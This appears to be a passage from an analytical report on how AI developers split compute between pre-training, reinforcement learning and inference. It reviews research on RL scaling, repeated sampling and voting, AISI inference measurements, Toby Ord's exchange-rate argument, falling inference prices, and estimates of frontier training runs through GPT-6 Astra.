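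Wilhelm and Kao allowed only two attempts at each problem. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found that far more attempts can be worthwhile. They defined the budget as the total number of rollouts, which equals the problems per batch times the attempts per problem times the number of update steps. Their experiments used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and took about 120,000 GPU-hours.

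The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. On problems that the starting model solved in 30–60% of attempts, it levelled off at about 512, and going up to 2,048 brought no further gain. Extra attempts mainly helped the model solve these problems more reliably. On problems that the starting model solved at most once in 16 attempts, extra attempts helped it find rare successes, but the best number was smaller because many attempts went to problems that it never solved and so learned nothing from. The compute was better used for more updates on the problems it sometimes solved.

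Cheng and colleagues also reduced the training set from 6,000 problems to 500. The best number of attempts then stopped rising at 256, and with 512 the model overfit, doing better on the training problems but worse on new ones. A company therefore can't increase RL spending indefinitely by making more attempts at the same problems. It also needs new problems of suitable difficulty, which cost money to make.

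### What RL adds to a pre-trained model

How much a company should spend on RL depends partly on whether RL teaches a model new abilities or brings out abilities it acquired in pre-training. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 for the second view, known as elicitation. They found that RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up when both had many attempts. If a model could already solve a problem once in 200 tries, RL might only have made the correct answer more common.

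*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports perhaps the clearest experiment for elicitation, because the researchers controlled which methods each model knew. They used an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic in which symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10 and counting returns to 0 after 10. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it had to find an unknown starting number. During fine-tuning, one group of models learned to work forwards through the operations, another learned to work backwards, and a third learned both methods without being told when to use each.

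All three then practised longer problems with RL. The models that knew only the forward method levelled off at about 60% and those that knew only the backward method at about 50%, and none of them discovered the method they lacked. The models that knew both reached at least 95%, mainly by learning which method suited which problem.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that RL changed few of the token choices made by a language model with 4 billion parameters, though it raised the model's success rate on 120 competition mathematics problems from 10% to 19.3%. They generated answers with the original model but substituted the RL model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of tokens. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% by itself. However,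 a sampling method that favoured the original model's own likelier answers produced no consistent gain. The experiment shows that the change was small, but it doesn't show that the original model could have found it alone, because the substituted tokens came from the RL model.

The best evidence that RL can teach new abilities comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They built the training set themselves, so they knew exactly what their 100-million-parameter models had seen. Pre-training covered arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved pass@128 on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the original model almost never solved. The gain was as much as 42%. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved only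 first-attempt accuracy, as Yue and colleagues had found.

The success of RL also depended on the pre-training data. When the models had to apply their arithmetic to a new kind of story, RL failed if such stories made up 0% or 0.1% of that data. It worked well from 1% upwards, even though the pre-training examples were of the simplest kind.

Experiments on combining skills fit this pattern. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that practised two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem required both. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on the chains, compared with 40.3% after RL on single problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained on a number puzzle also learned to solve larger problems with solution structures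 they had not seen in training.

Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as new. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also saw models get better at problems longer than those in fine-tuning, but they describe this as improving a method the models already had. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call a similar result a true gain in capability. In both experiments, RL extended and combined what a model already knew but did not supply a missing basic ingredient. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limits of standard RL to problems on which every attempt fails, because these give no training signal. It proposes ordering problems by difficulty to get around this.

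The experiments support the view that RL can build new abilities on top of existing ones, but that pre-training still has to supply the abilities it starts from. Spending on the two should therefore grow together, and a company can keep spending on RL as long as it has problems slightly beyond the model's current reach. If RL only brought out existing abilities, it would stop helping once the model reliably gave the best answers it could already produce, and further money should go to pre-training.

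Even if RL only elicits abilities the model already has, it could still justify a large budget. A customer usually wants one good answer, and a solution that appears once in 200 attempts is of little use if nobody can pick it out. In the chess experiment, gains in pass@1 justified RL's 20–28% share of compute, although pass@16 hardly improved. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it made some very unlikely correct moves more likely but also reinforced wrong ones.

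Some compute can also go to mid-training, a stage between pre-training and RL. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that, for the same total compute, mid-training on problems near the limit of a model's ability followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Like the analytical model, this suggests that some of the compute a company might put into RL would be better used to prepare the model for RL.

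### From small models to frontier runs

The chess formula covers total budgets of up to 10^21 FLOP, but training a 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9,000 times as much compute. If the best RL share kept rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase in model size, it would reach roughly half at 680 billion parameters, but there is little evidence that the trend extends that far. When Shen and colleagues left out the 680-million-parameter runs and predicted them from the smaller models, the typical error was about three times as large as for any other size. The analytical model also shows how the trend could reverse.

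Chess probably favours RL more than language does. Shen and colleagues found that loss fell much faster with additional data in chess than DeepMind had found for language, so the benefit of more data also ran out sooner. Pre-training on language may keep helping for longer, in which case the best RL share would rise more slowly. The test also favoured RL, because both the RL training and the test used puzzles. A general-purpose language model also has to know facts, write well and handle requests that RL did not cover, all of which depend heavily on pre-training.

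The relationship between pre-training and RL is more likely to carry over than the percentages. Shen and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, using 14 copies pre-trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. Models with more pre-training again scored higher after RL and improved faster during it, but the researchers did not estimate the best split in this test.

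The S-shaped curves come from conditions closer to those in industry. Khatri and colleagues' longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. They give the same figure for the RL training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, though their own run used newer chips. R1-Zero's RL used only 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training, but RL runs have since become much larger. Beam's took four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs, or roughly 7 million GPU-hours, which is 70 times the longest run for which Khatri and colleagues tested their predictions. A developer at that scale would have to fit new curves to its own model and problems, since a ceiling measured on one set of mathematics problems is a poor guide to the ceiling for an agent that practises programming, research and office work.

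## How much capability extra inference compute buys, and what it costs

When a model is close to the ceiling of its RL run, a company can still get better answers through inference scaling, which means letting the model use more compute on each task. Unlike training, this adds to the cost of every task. Whether it can replace training therefore depends on how much each extra dollar improves the answers and on which kinds of task it improves.

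In 2024, Snell and colleagues showed that well-chosen uses of inference compute could improve reasoning more than using a larger model, according to *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026). Models have changed so much since then that measurements on recent ones better indicate the size of the gains.

### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and teams

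Roberts and colleagues sort the methods into internal, sequential and parallel scaling. In internal scaling, a reasoning model reasons at greater length on harder tasks. In sequential scaling, the model drafts an answer, looks for faults and revises. Both lengthen a single run. The compute required rises at least in proportion to the number of tokens, and faster once the text is long enough for attention to take up a significant share of it. A longer run stops helping when the model lacks a fact it can't work out by reasoning, or when it keeps returning to the same wrong answer.

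In parallel scaling, the model makes several independent attempts and something then selects one of them. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the cost of k attempts as k(C_p + C_v) + C_o, where C_p is the cost of producing an attempt, C_v the cost of checking it and C_o the cost of coordinating them all. If an attempt costs $1, a check 20 cents and coordination $2, ten attempts cost $14 and a hundred cost $122. The benefit grows more slowly than the cost. A model that solves a problem in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in twenty.

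In a team of agents, one model divides a job among several copies, which work at the same time, and then combines their results. This works best when the parts are independent, as in a search through many documents. If each part depends on the one before, most of the team has to wait. The fixed coordination cost in the formula suits a team whose members send short reports only to a leader. If every agent has to read every other agent's report, the company pays for 90 readings with ten agents and 380 with twenty.

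Combining several answers can also reduce accuracy. In recursive self-aggregation, a model reads several earlier answers, writes an improved one, and repeats this over several rounds. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, found that the method's accuracy declined as the pool of answers grew. A poor answer kept after one round affects everything the model writes in later rounds.

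### Finding a right answer and recognising it

Repeated attempts still help the strongest models. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests work on a computer's command line, allowing five attempts instead of one raises the chance of at least one success (pass@5 versus pass@1) by 13.0 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, according to figures from Buvanesh and colleagues. Users get the whole gain only if they can identify a successful attempt. A programmer can do this with a complete set of tests, but a client with five conflicting pieces of legal advice has no such test.

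Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain why the two cases differ so much. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. Ten attempts then have a 97% chance of including the right answer. If nothing can check the answers, a common method is to choose the most frequent one. With a thousand attempts, that answer is almost always wrong, so this method does worse than a single attempt, which is right 30% of the time.

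Voting helps on questions where the model's most common answer is right, so accuracy across a whole test levels off at the proportion of such questions. Bay and Yearick find that the result of the vote stops changing within a few dozen attempts, after which more attempts only add to the cost.

A model can also judge its own attempts, but this has a similar limit. Buvanesh and colleagues had two small models, with 4 billion and 20 billion parameters, make 128 attempts at each of several mathematics, puzzle and programming problems. Their method, SCORPIO, shuffles the attempts into random groups of four, has the model score each group together, and averages the scores over many rounds. On mathematics and puzzles, it beat the best rival method by 2 to 7 points. Accuracy still levelled off, on average, 14.3 points below the proportion of problems with at least one correct attempt.

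More judging didn't close the gap because it removes a judge's random errors but not its consistent ones. Averaging many comparisons makes the right answer win almost every time if the judge prefers it to a wrong one in 70% of them, but makes a mistake almost certain if the judge prefers the wrong answer that often. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that consistent errors would account for 91–99% of the remaining ranking error at large budgets. Removing them would require a better judge, which usually means more training.

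Some answers that look impossible to check can be broken into parts that are easier to check. *FineVerify* (2026) tested this with agents that search for hard-to-find information, checking each candidate answer against a list of detailed sub-questions and requiring evidence for each. Accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16 and was still rising, whereas voting brought almost no gain. The checks also use compute, so the improvement takes much more compute than the 16 searches alone.

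### Measurements on recent models

The most systematic measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They used five tests and added earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests on a partly different set of models.

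On the five main tests, each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens. When the text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but a run ended if three in a row were essentially the same. After each submission, the model received a verdict of right or wrong in half of the runs and only an acknowledgement in the other half. Each model had five runs per task under each condition.

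| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
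| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains are averages over the six models, and the budgets grew by very different factors. TerminalBench's budget rose by only 37%. If its score kept rising at the same rate, a tenfold increase in budget would add about 9 points, not far below the FrontierMath result. HealthBench's budget rose more than 600-fold for almost no gain, because all six models' scores had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise, since the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

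All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the budget limit of 10 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving on a set of short hacking challenges at the limit of 50 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of these challenges only after using at least 10 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

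These curves overstate what a user without a checker would get. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, even when the model didn't identify it as correct. In the runs without feedback, scoring only the first or last submission lowered results on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then changed it. Scores didn't drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct answer kept it.

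Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmission added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it didn't. Without feedback, models also tended to stop making use of their token budgets. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 92% to 100% of the runs without feedback ended because the model was repeating itself. Giving these models ten times as many tokens would therefore have made little difference.

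McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget, again counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The ten runs raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, but added only 3 to 6 points on the other three tests, where a program can check the result. Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench need another language model to grade the answers, so much of the apparent benefit of parallel attempts is on tasks where users would find it hardest to tell which run succeeded.

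The newer models gained less from splitting the inference budget across several runs. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. Newer models also solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably, but they did not consistently need fewer tokens. Better training has therefore made large inference budgets more useful on long tasks, so spending on training and inference can grow together.

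### Ord's separation of RL from longer reasoning

Reasoning models combined more RL training with longer reasoning. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, the best models have improved by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. The index doesn't show how much of the faster progress came from RL and how much came from longer reasoning.

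In October 2025 Toby Ord tried to separate the gain from RL from the gain from longer answers, using published results for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, and the previous version of Sonnet. He assumed that the RL had started from that earlier version. He plotted test scores against the number of tokens in the answers, on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase. The reasoning model's results at different lengths lay close to a straight line, and the earlier model lay a little below it. The vertical distance from the earlier model to the line is the gain from RL at the same number of tokens. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers, up to about 30 times as long.

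| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

RL's total contribution was probably larger than 8% to 37% of the improvement, because RL also taught the later model to make good use of 30 times as many tokens, which the earlier model probably could not have done. Ord's shares show how much of the gain a company has to pay for again with every answer. They come from only one pair of models, and Ord had to guess that they were a pair, though he argues that a better starting model would make the direct gain from RL even smaller.

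### An exchange rate between RL and inference

Ord then estimated how much extra RL compute it takes to improve scores as much as a given increase in inference compute. His main evidence is the chart in OpenAI's o1 announcement, which plots scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against RL compute in one half and inference compute in the other. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but both are logarithmic and seem to cover about a hundredfold range. Over that range, extra inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, and extra RL raised it from about 33% to 66%.

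A tenfold increase in inference compute added about 30 points, while a tenfold increase in RL compute added 16 or 17. RL needed nearly twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, so matching an increase in inference compute takes roughly the square of that increase in RL compute. For example, matching 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more RL compute, and matching 3 times more takes about 10 times more.

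Ord checked the estimate against other OpenAI charts. One from the launch of o3, the successor to o1, shows the AIME score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, which is close to the same slope. In charts of score against tokens, o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 had about ten times as much RL compute. The same charts show a similar gap between o3 and GPT-5. A further tenfold increase in RL compute would fit that gap, but this is weak support because Ord doesn't know how much GPT-5 had.

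Even at this exchange rate, RL was good value at first because companies used so little of it. Suppose pre-training costs 100 units and RL costs 1. Ten times more RL raises the total from 101 to 110, or about 9%, whereas the same improvement from inference would triple the cost of every answer. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, ten times more RL raises the total from 200 to 1,100. Ord took a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 as a sign that xAI was already spending as much on RL as on pre-training, and thought other leading companies were close to doing so. He concluded that cheap growth in RL was nearly over and that further gains would have to come mainly from inference.

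Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the RL data are too limited for such a conclusion. Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts with unnumbered axes, and the slope also depends on the RL method. Denain cites smaller experiments in which one method's slope was more than twice another's. If better methods had doubled the slope in the o1 chart, a hundredfold increase in RL compute would add about 66 points, slightly more than the same increase in inference compute. Matching a gain from inference would then no longer require the square of that increase in RL compute, as it does under Ord's exchange rate.

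Denain adds that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of total costs, and that much of the later effort went into applying RL to new kinds of work. That effort wouldn't show up in a score on one mathematics competition. But he agrees with Ord that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve, and that RL makes new tasks possible largely by making longer outputs useful.

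The exchange rate is best treated as a description of OpenAI's early reasoning models on competition mathematics. Developers have also kept spending on RL past the point where Ord expected it to become unattractive. Reflection, for example, used more GPU time for Beam's RL than for its pre-training. That is one company's judgement, and RL's share would be smaller if measured in FLOP, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that RL is no longer worth scaling.

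### Larger tasks or more compute for the same work

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord also argued that the cost of using the best agents is rising unsustainably. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. Ord used a METR chart to work out what agents cost per hour of human work replaced. At their cheapest points, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for the human engineers.

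Hourly costs rose steeply as each model neared its limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it still failed half of the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that part of the growth in time horizons comes from unsustainable spending on inference. He warns that the chart covers few models and that METR's prices for the OpenAI models may have been too high.

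*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that a task can cost more simply because it involves more work. It would count a higher cost as inference scaling only if the cost had risen relative to a human's. Suppose an engineer charges $100 an hour and last year's model did one-hour tasks for $5 each. If this year's model does eight-hour tasks for $40 each, the cost per task has risen eightfold but is still 5% of the human price.

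Now suppose the new model needs $400 for the eight-hour task. The cost has risen 80-fold, by a factor of 8 because the task is longer and a factor of 10 because the model uses more compute for the same amount of work. The model now costs half as much as the engineer. Repeating that step would let it do 64-hour tasks for $32,000, which is five times the engineer's price, so progress of this kind soon stops being worth paying for.

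The same split applies to Ord's figures for GPT-5. The two-hour task costs $240 and the 45-minute task about $10, so the longer one costs about 24 times as much. It is 2.7 times as long, and each hour of it costs about 9 times as much. Pushing a single model towards its limit is therefore mostly inference scaling in Redwood Research's sense. Ord and Redwood disagree about what happens when a better model replaces it. Redwood suspects that progress in 2025 came mostly from models that could do longer tasks at the same low fraction of human cost, but it illustrates the point with invented data.

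Measurements from AISI give that view some support. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking challenges, the fewest tokens any agent needed to succeed grew roughly as human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person eight times as long therefore needs about 4.3 to 8 times as many tokens, so token use grows no faster than human working time. These figures come from the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, so they show the minimum a task requires rather than what a customer usually pays.

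In other AISI results on hacking challenges, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of human work to 14. The budget grew 20-fold and the task length 7-fold, so if the longest tasks used the whole budget, the tokens used per hour of human work nearly tripled. The larger budget could still be worth buying if tokens are cheap compared with an expert's time.

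### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Ord's concern about repeated costs also weakens if those costs fall quickly. In Denain's example from FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. Denain put the general trend at very roughly a 5-fold to 10-fold fall in cost a year.

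Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give a later and higher estimate. They tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At the end of January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall in price.

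How fast prices fall depends on the test and on how long ago models first reached the score. Prices fell 7-fold to 10-fold a year on games and 16-fold to 19-fold on mathematics. The price of a newly reached score fell by 66% in a quarter, but two years later it was falling by only 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competition removes the premium. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, and the compute needed for each answer falls more slowly than the price.

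Training aimed at the tests may exaggerate the trend too. Prices fell faster on tests without randomised elements, which developers can prepare for more easily, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. Denain warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on tests and seem more brittle elsewhere, so prices for ordinary work may be falling more slowly. Estimates based on the cost of a correct answer also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

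The estimates are still strong evidence that an expensive capability does not stay expensive. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and about $6 in two. A company that needs expensive inference to offer a new capability may therefore face that expense for only a year or two, as long as its customers keep wanting the same capability.

Customers' spending can rise even when existing tasks get cheaper, because they often want harder tasks done. If the price of a $1,000 task drops to $77 and the same customer then pays $3,000 for a task that no model could do before, the bill triples. Spending on a task also triples if its price falls 13-fold and customers run it 39 times as often. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that total compute spending, including research, grew fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI while the price of a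 given score was falling.

The falling price of inference doesn't show that money is moving away from training, because part of the fall comes from additional training. A company can make inference cheaper by overtraining a small model, training it to imitate a larger one, or using RL to teach it to reason in fewer tokens, all of which add to R&D spending. According to Denain, for example, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much shorter between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

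## Whether pre-training runs have kept growing

Cheaper inference depends partly on further training, but that training could be entirely RL on an old base model. Released models are therefore better evidence of whether pre-training is still growing. Developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train their leading models, so most figures are outsiders' estimates.

### How outsiders estimate a training run

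If a developer publishes a model's size and amount of training data, the 6ND rule gives the training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* uses a general form of the rule that counts data again each time it is repeated. Beam's 23 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens give about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its pre-training.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the training compute of their leading models secret. Researchers estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run, the top speed of each chip and the utilisation, which is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP a second, so at full speed the cluster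 would have performed 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about a third.

Each factor has its own error, and the errors multiply. Dario Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If the run cost $40 million, at $4 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation, it took about 10^25 FLOP. If it cost $80 million, at $2 per H100-hour and 50% utilisation, and used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed, it took about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Both estimates are consistent with Amodei's statement, but they differ 13-fold.

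For some models, Epoch AI has too little information to use either method, so it infers the compute from test scores. These estimates can't be used to detect a move away from pre-training, because they rest on the assumption that a good score reflects a large training run. If the score comes from RL or better methods instead, the estimate is too high.

### The record from GPT-4 to GPT-6

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
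|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2 × 10^26 | 10 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 25 |
| GPT-5 series | from August 2025 | about 4 × 10^25 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 6 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 | 30 to 100 |

These figures cover the whole final training run, including RL. The Grok 4 figure comes from Epoch AI, which in mid-2026 still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. The figures for GPT-4.5 and the GPT-5 series are based on multiples that Ord took from Epoch AI's estimates.

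The range for GPT-6 Astra is a rough calculation from news reports. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as the first trained on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate data centre in Texas. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) adds that training lasted 90 to 120 days, but gives no source for this. If the chips were Nvidia GB200s, which each reach about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP a second, and utilisation was 30–40%, the run used between 6 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. 8-bit arithmetic could have doubled the upper figure. Infobae puts the cost at $500 million to $1 billion, compared with the roughly $500 million that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

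The largest runs have kept growing, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 used 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 28 months later, a fourfold increase a year. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the increase was between 2.6-fold and 3.7-fold a year. At OpenAI's old pace of about 100-fold per generation, GPT-6 would have used 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4.

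### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a leading developer shrinking its training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the cut to the methods behind reasoning models. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, which covers fine-tuning and RL. The new methods made post-training so effective that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

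Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a developer could match its performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate and depends on the test, but it explains how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 on work such as programming after a smaller training run.

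Applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 would have produced an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was short of time. RL on a larger model requires slower and more expensive experiments, and OpenAI would have needed more practice tasks than it had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and many people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

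Although GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, once experiments are included.

In September 2025 Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that RL compute could grow quickly only while it was a small part of total training compute, and that OpenAI was about to receive many more chips. The forecast appears to have been right. The length of the GPT-6 run is the least certain input to the compute estimate, but at 35% utilisation 100,000 GB200s would exceed GPT-4.5's estimated total in less than four weeks. It is harder to establish how much of the increase went to pre-training, because the chip count doesn't show how compute was split between pre-training and RL.

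### What developers have disclosed about RL's share

The few public figures on RL measure different things. The most direct is DeepSeek's figure for R1-Zero, whose RL used 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training. But it dates from January 2025, when developers were only starting to scale up RL.

OpenAI disclosed that o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1, but this ratio doesn't show what share of either model's total compute went to RL. Assuming the two base models were the same size, o3's RL used about 10% as much compute as its pre-training if o1's used 1%, and about 50% if o1's used 5%.

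The Grok 4 chart compares RL with pre-training, and Ord read it as showing equal spending on the two, but the split in compute depends on which unit xAI used. If xAI counted FLOP, pre-training took half of the estimated total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 12 times GPT-4's total. If it counted GPU-hours, and the chips ran at a third of their pre-training efficiency during RL, pre-training took three-quarters of the FLOP, or about 19 times GPT-4's total. Either way, xAI used far more compute to pre-train Grok 4 than OpenAI had used for GPT-4, so pre-training grew as well as RL.

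Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it was 1% of pre-training compute in September 2024, it would have caught up by May 2025, two months before the release of Grok 4. The match is rough because developers started at different times, but it suggests that xAI's claim was plausible. It also means that RL could grow while adding almost nothing to the total compute budget for only about a year.

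### Whether pre-training stalled

After GPT-4, growth in training compute paused, but mainly in the models people used. For two and a half years, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI, while the largest runs kept growing. Some very large models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than smaller rivals.

One explanation is that extra pre-training was no longer improving models enough to justify it. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, collects the reports behind this view. Bloomberg reported that a forthcoming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. The Information reported that Orion, the model OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5, improved on its predecessors, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

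The chip research firm SemiAnalysis disputed this reading. It reported that Anthropic had finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, which performed as well as its size would predict. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic kept the model in-house to generate training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prices at the time make this plausible. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the earlier Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so if it could transfer most of a large model's ability to a smaller one, it had little reason to sell the large one. If SemiAnalysis was right, the record of released models understates how much pre-training companies were doing. A single model's training compute would also be harder to define, because part of what Sonnet learned would have come from the run that produced 3.5 Opus.

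Ord has made the most careful case for a stall. He separates three things that people say have stalled: the statistical law linking compute to prediction error, the yearly growth in pre-training compute, and the practical benefit of each tenfold increase. He doesn't dispute the law, but he argues that yearly growth for leading models fell from more than tenfold to less than threefold, and that each tenfold increase also became less useful. OpenAI soon withdrew GPT-4.5, and Ord estimates that xAI had scaled the most but had only about the fifth-best model. He says the slump may be temporary.

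The main objection draws on the work of Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, while GPT-4 used about 100 times as much as GPT-3. Under a smooth scaling law, each tenfold increase reduces the avoidable part of the error by about the same percentage, so GPT-4.5 should have brought about one such reduction, compared with about two for GPT-4. People who expected another improvement of the same size were therefore bound to be disappointed, even if returns had not changed. On this view, a full hundredfold increase has to wait for data centres that companies will finish between 2028 and 2030.

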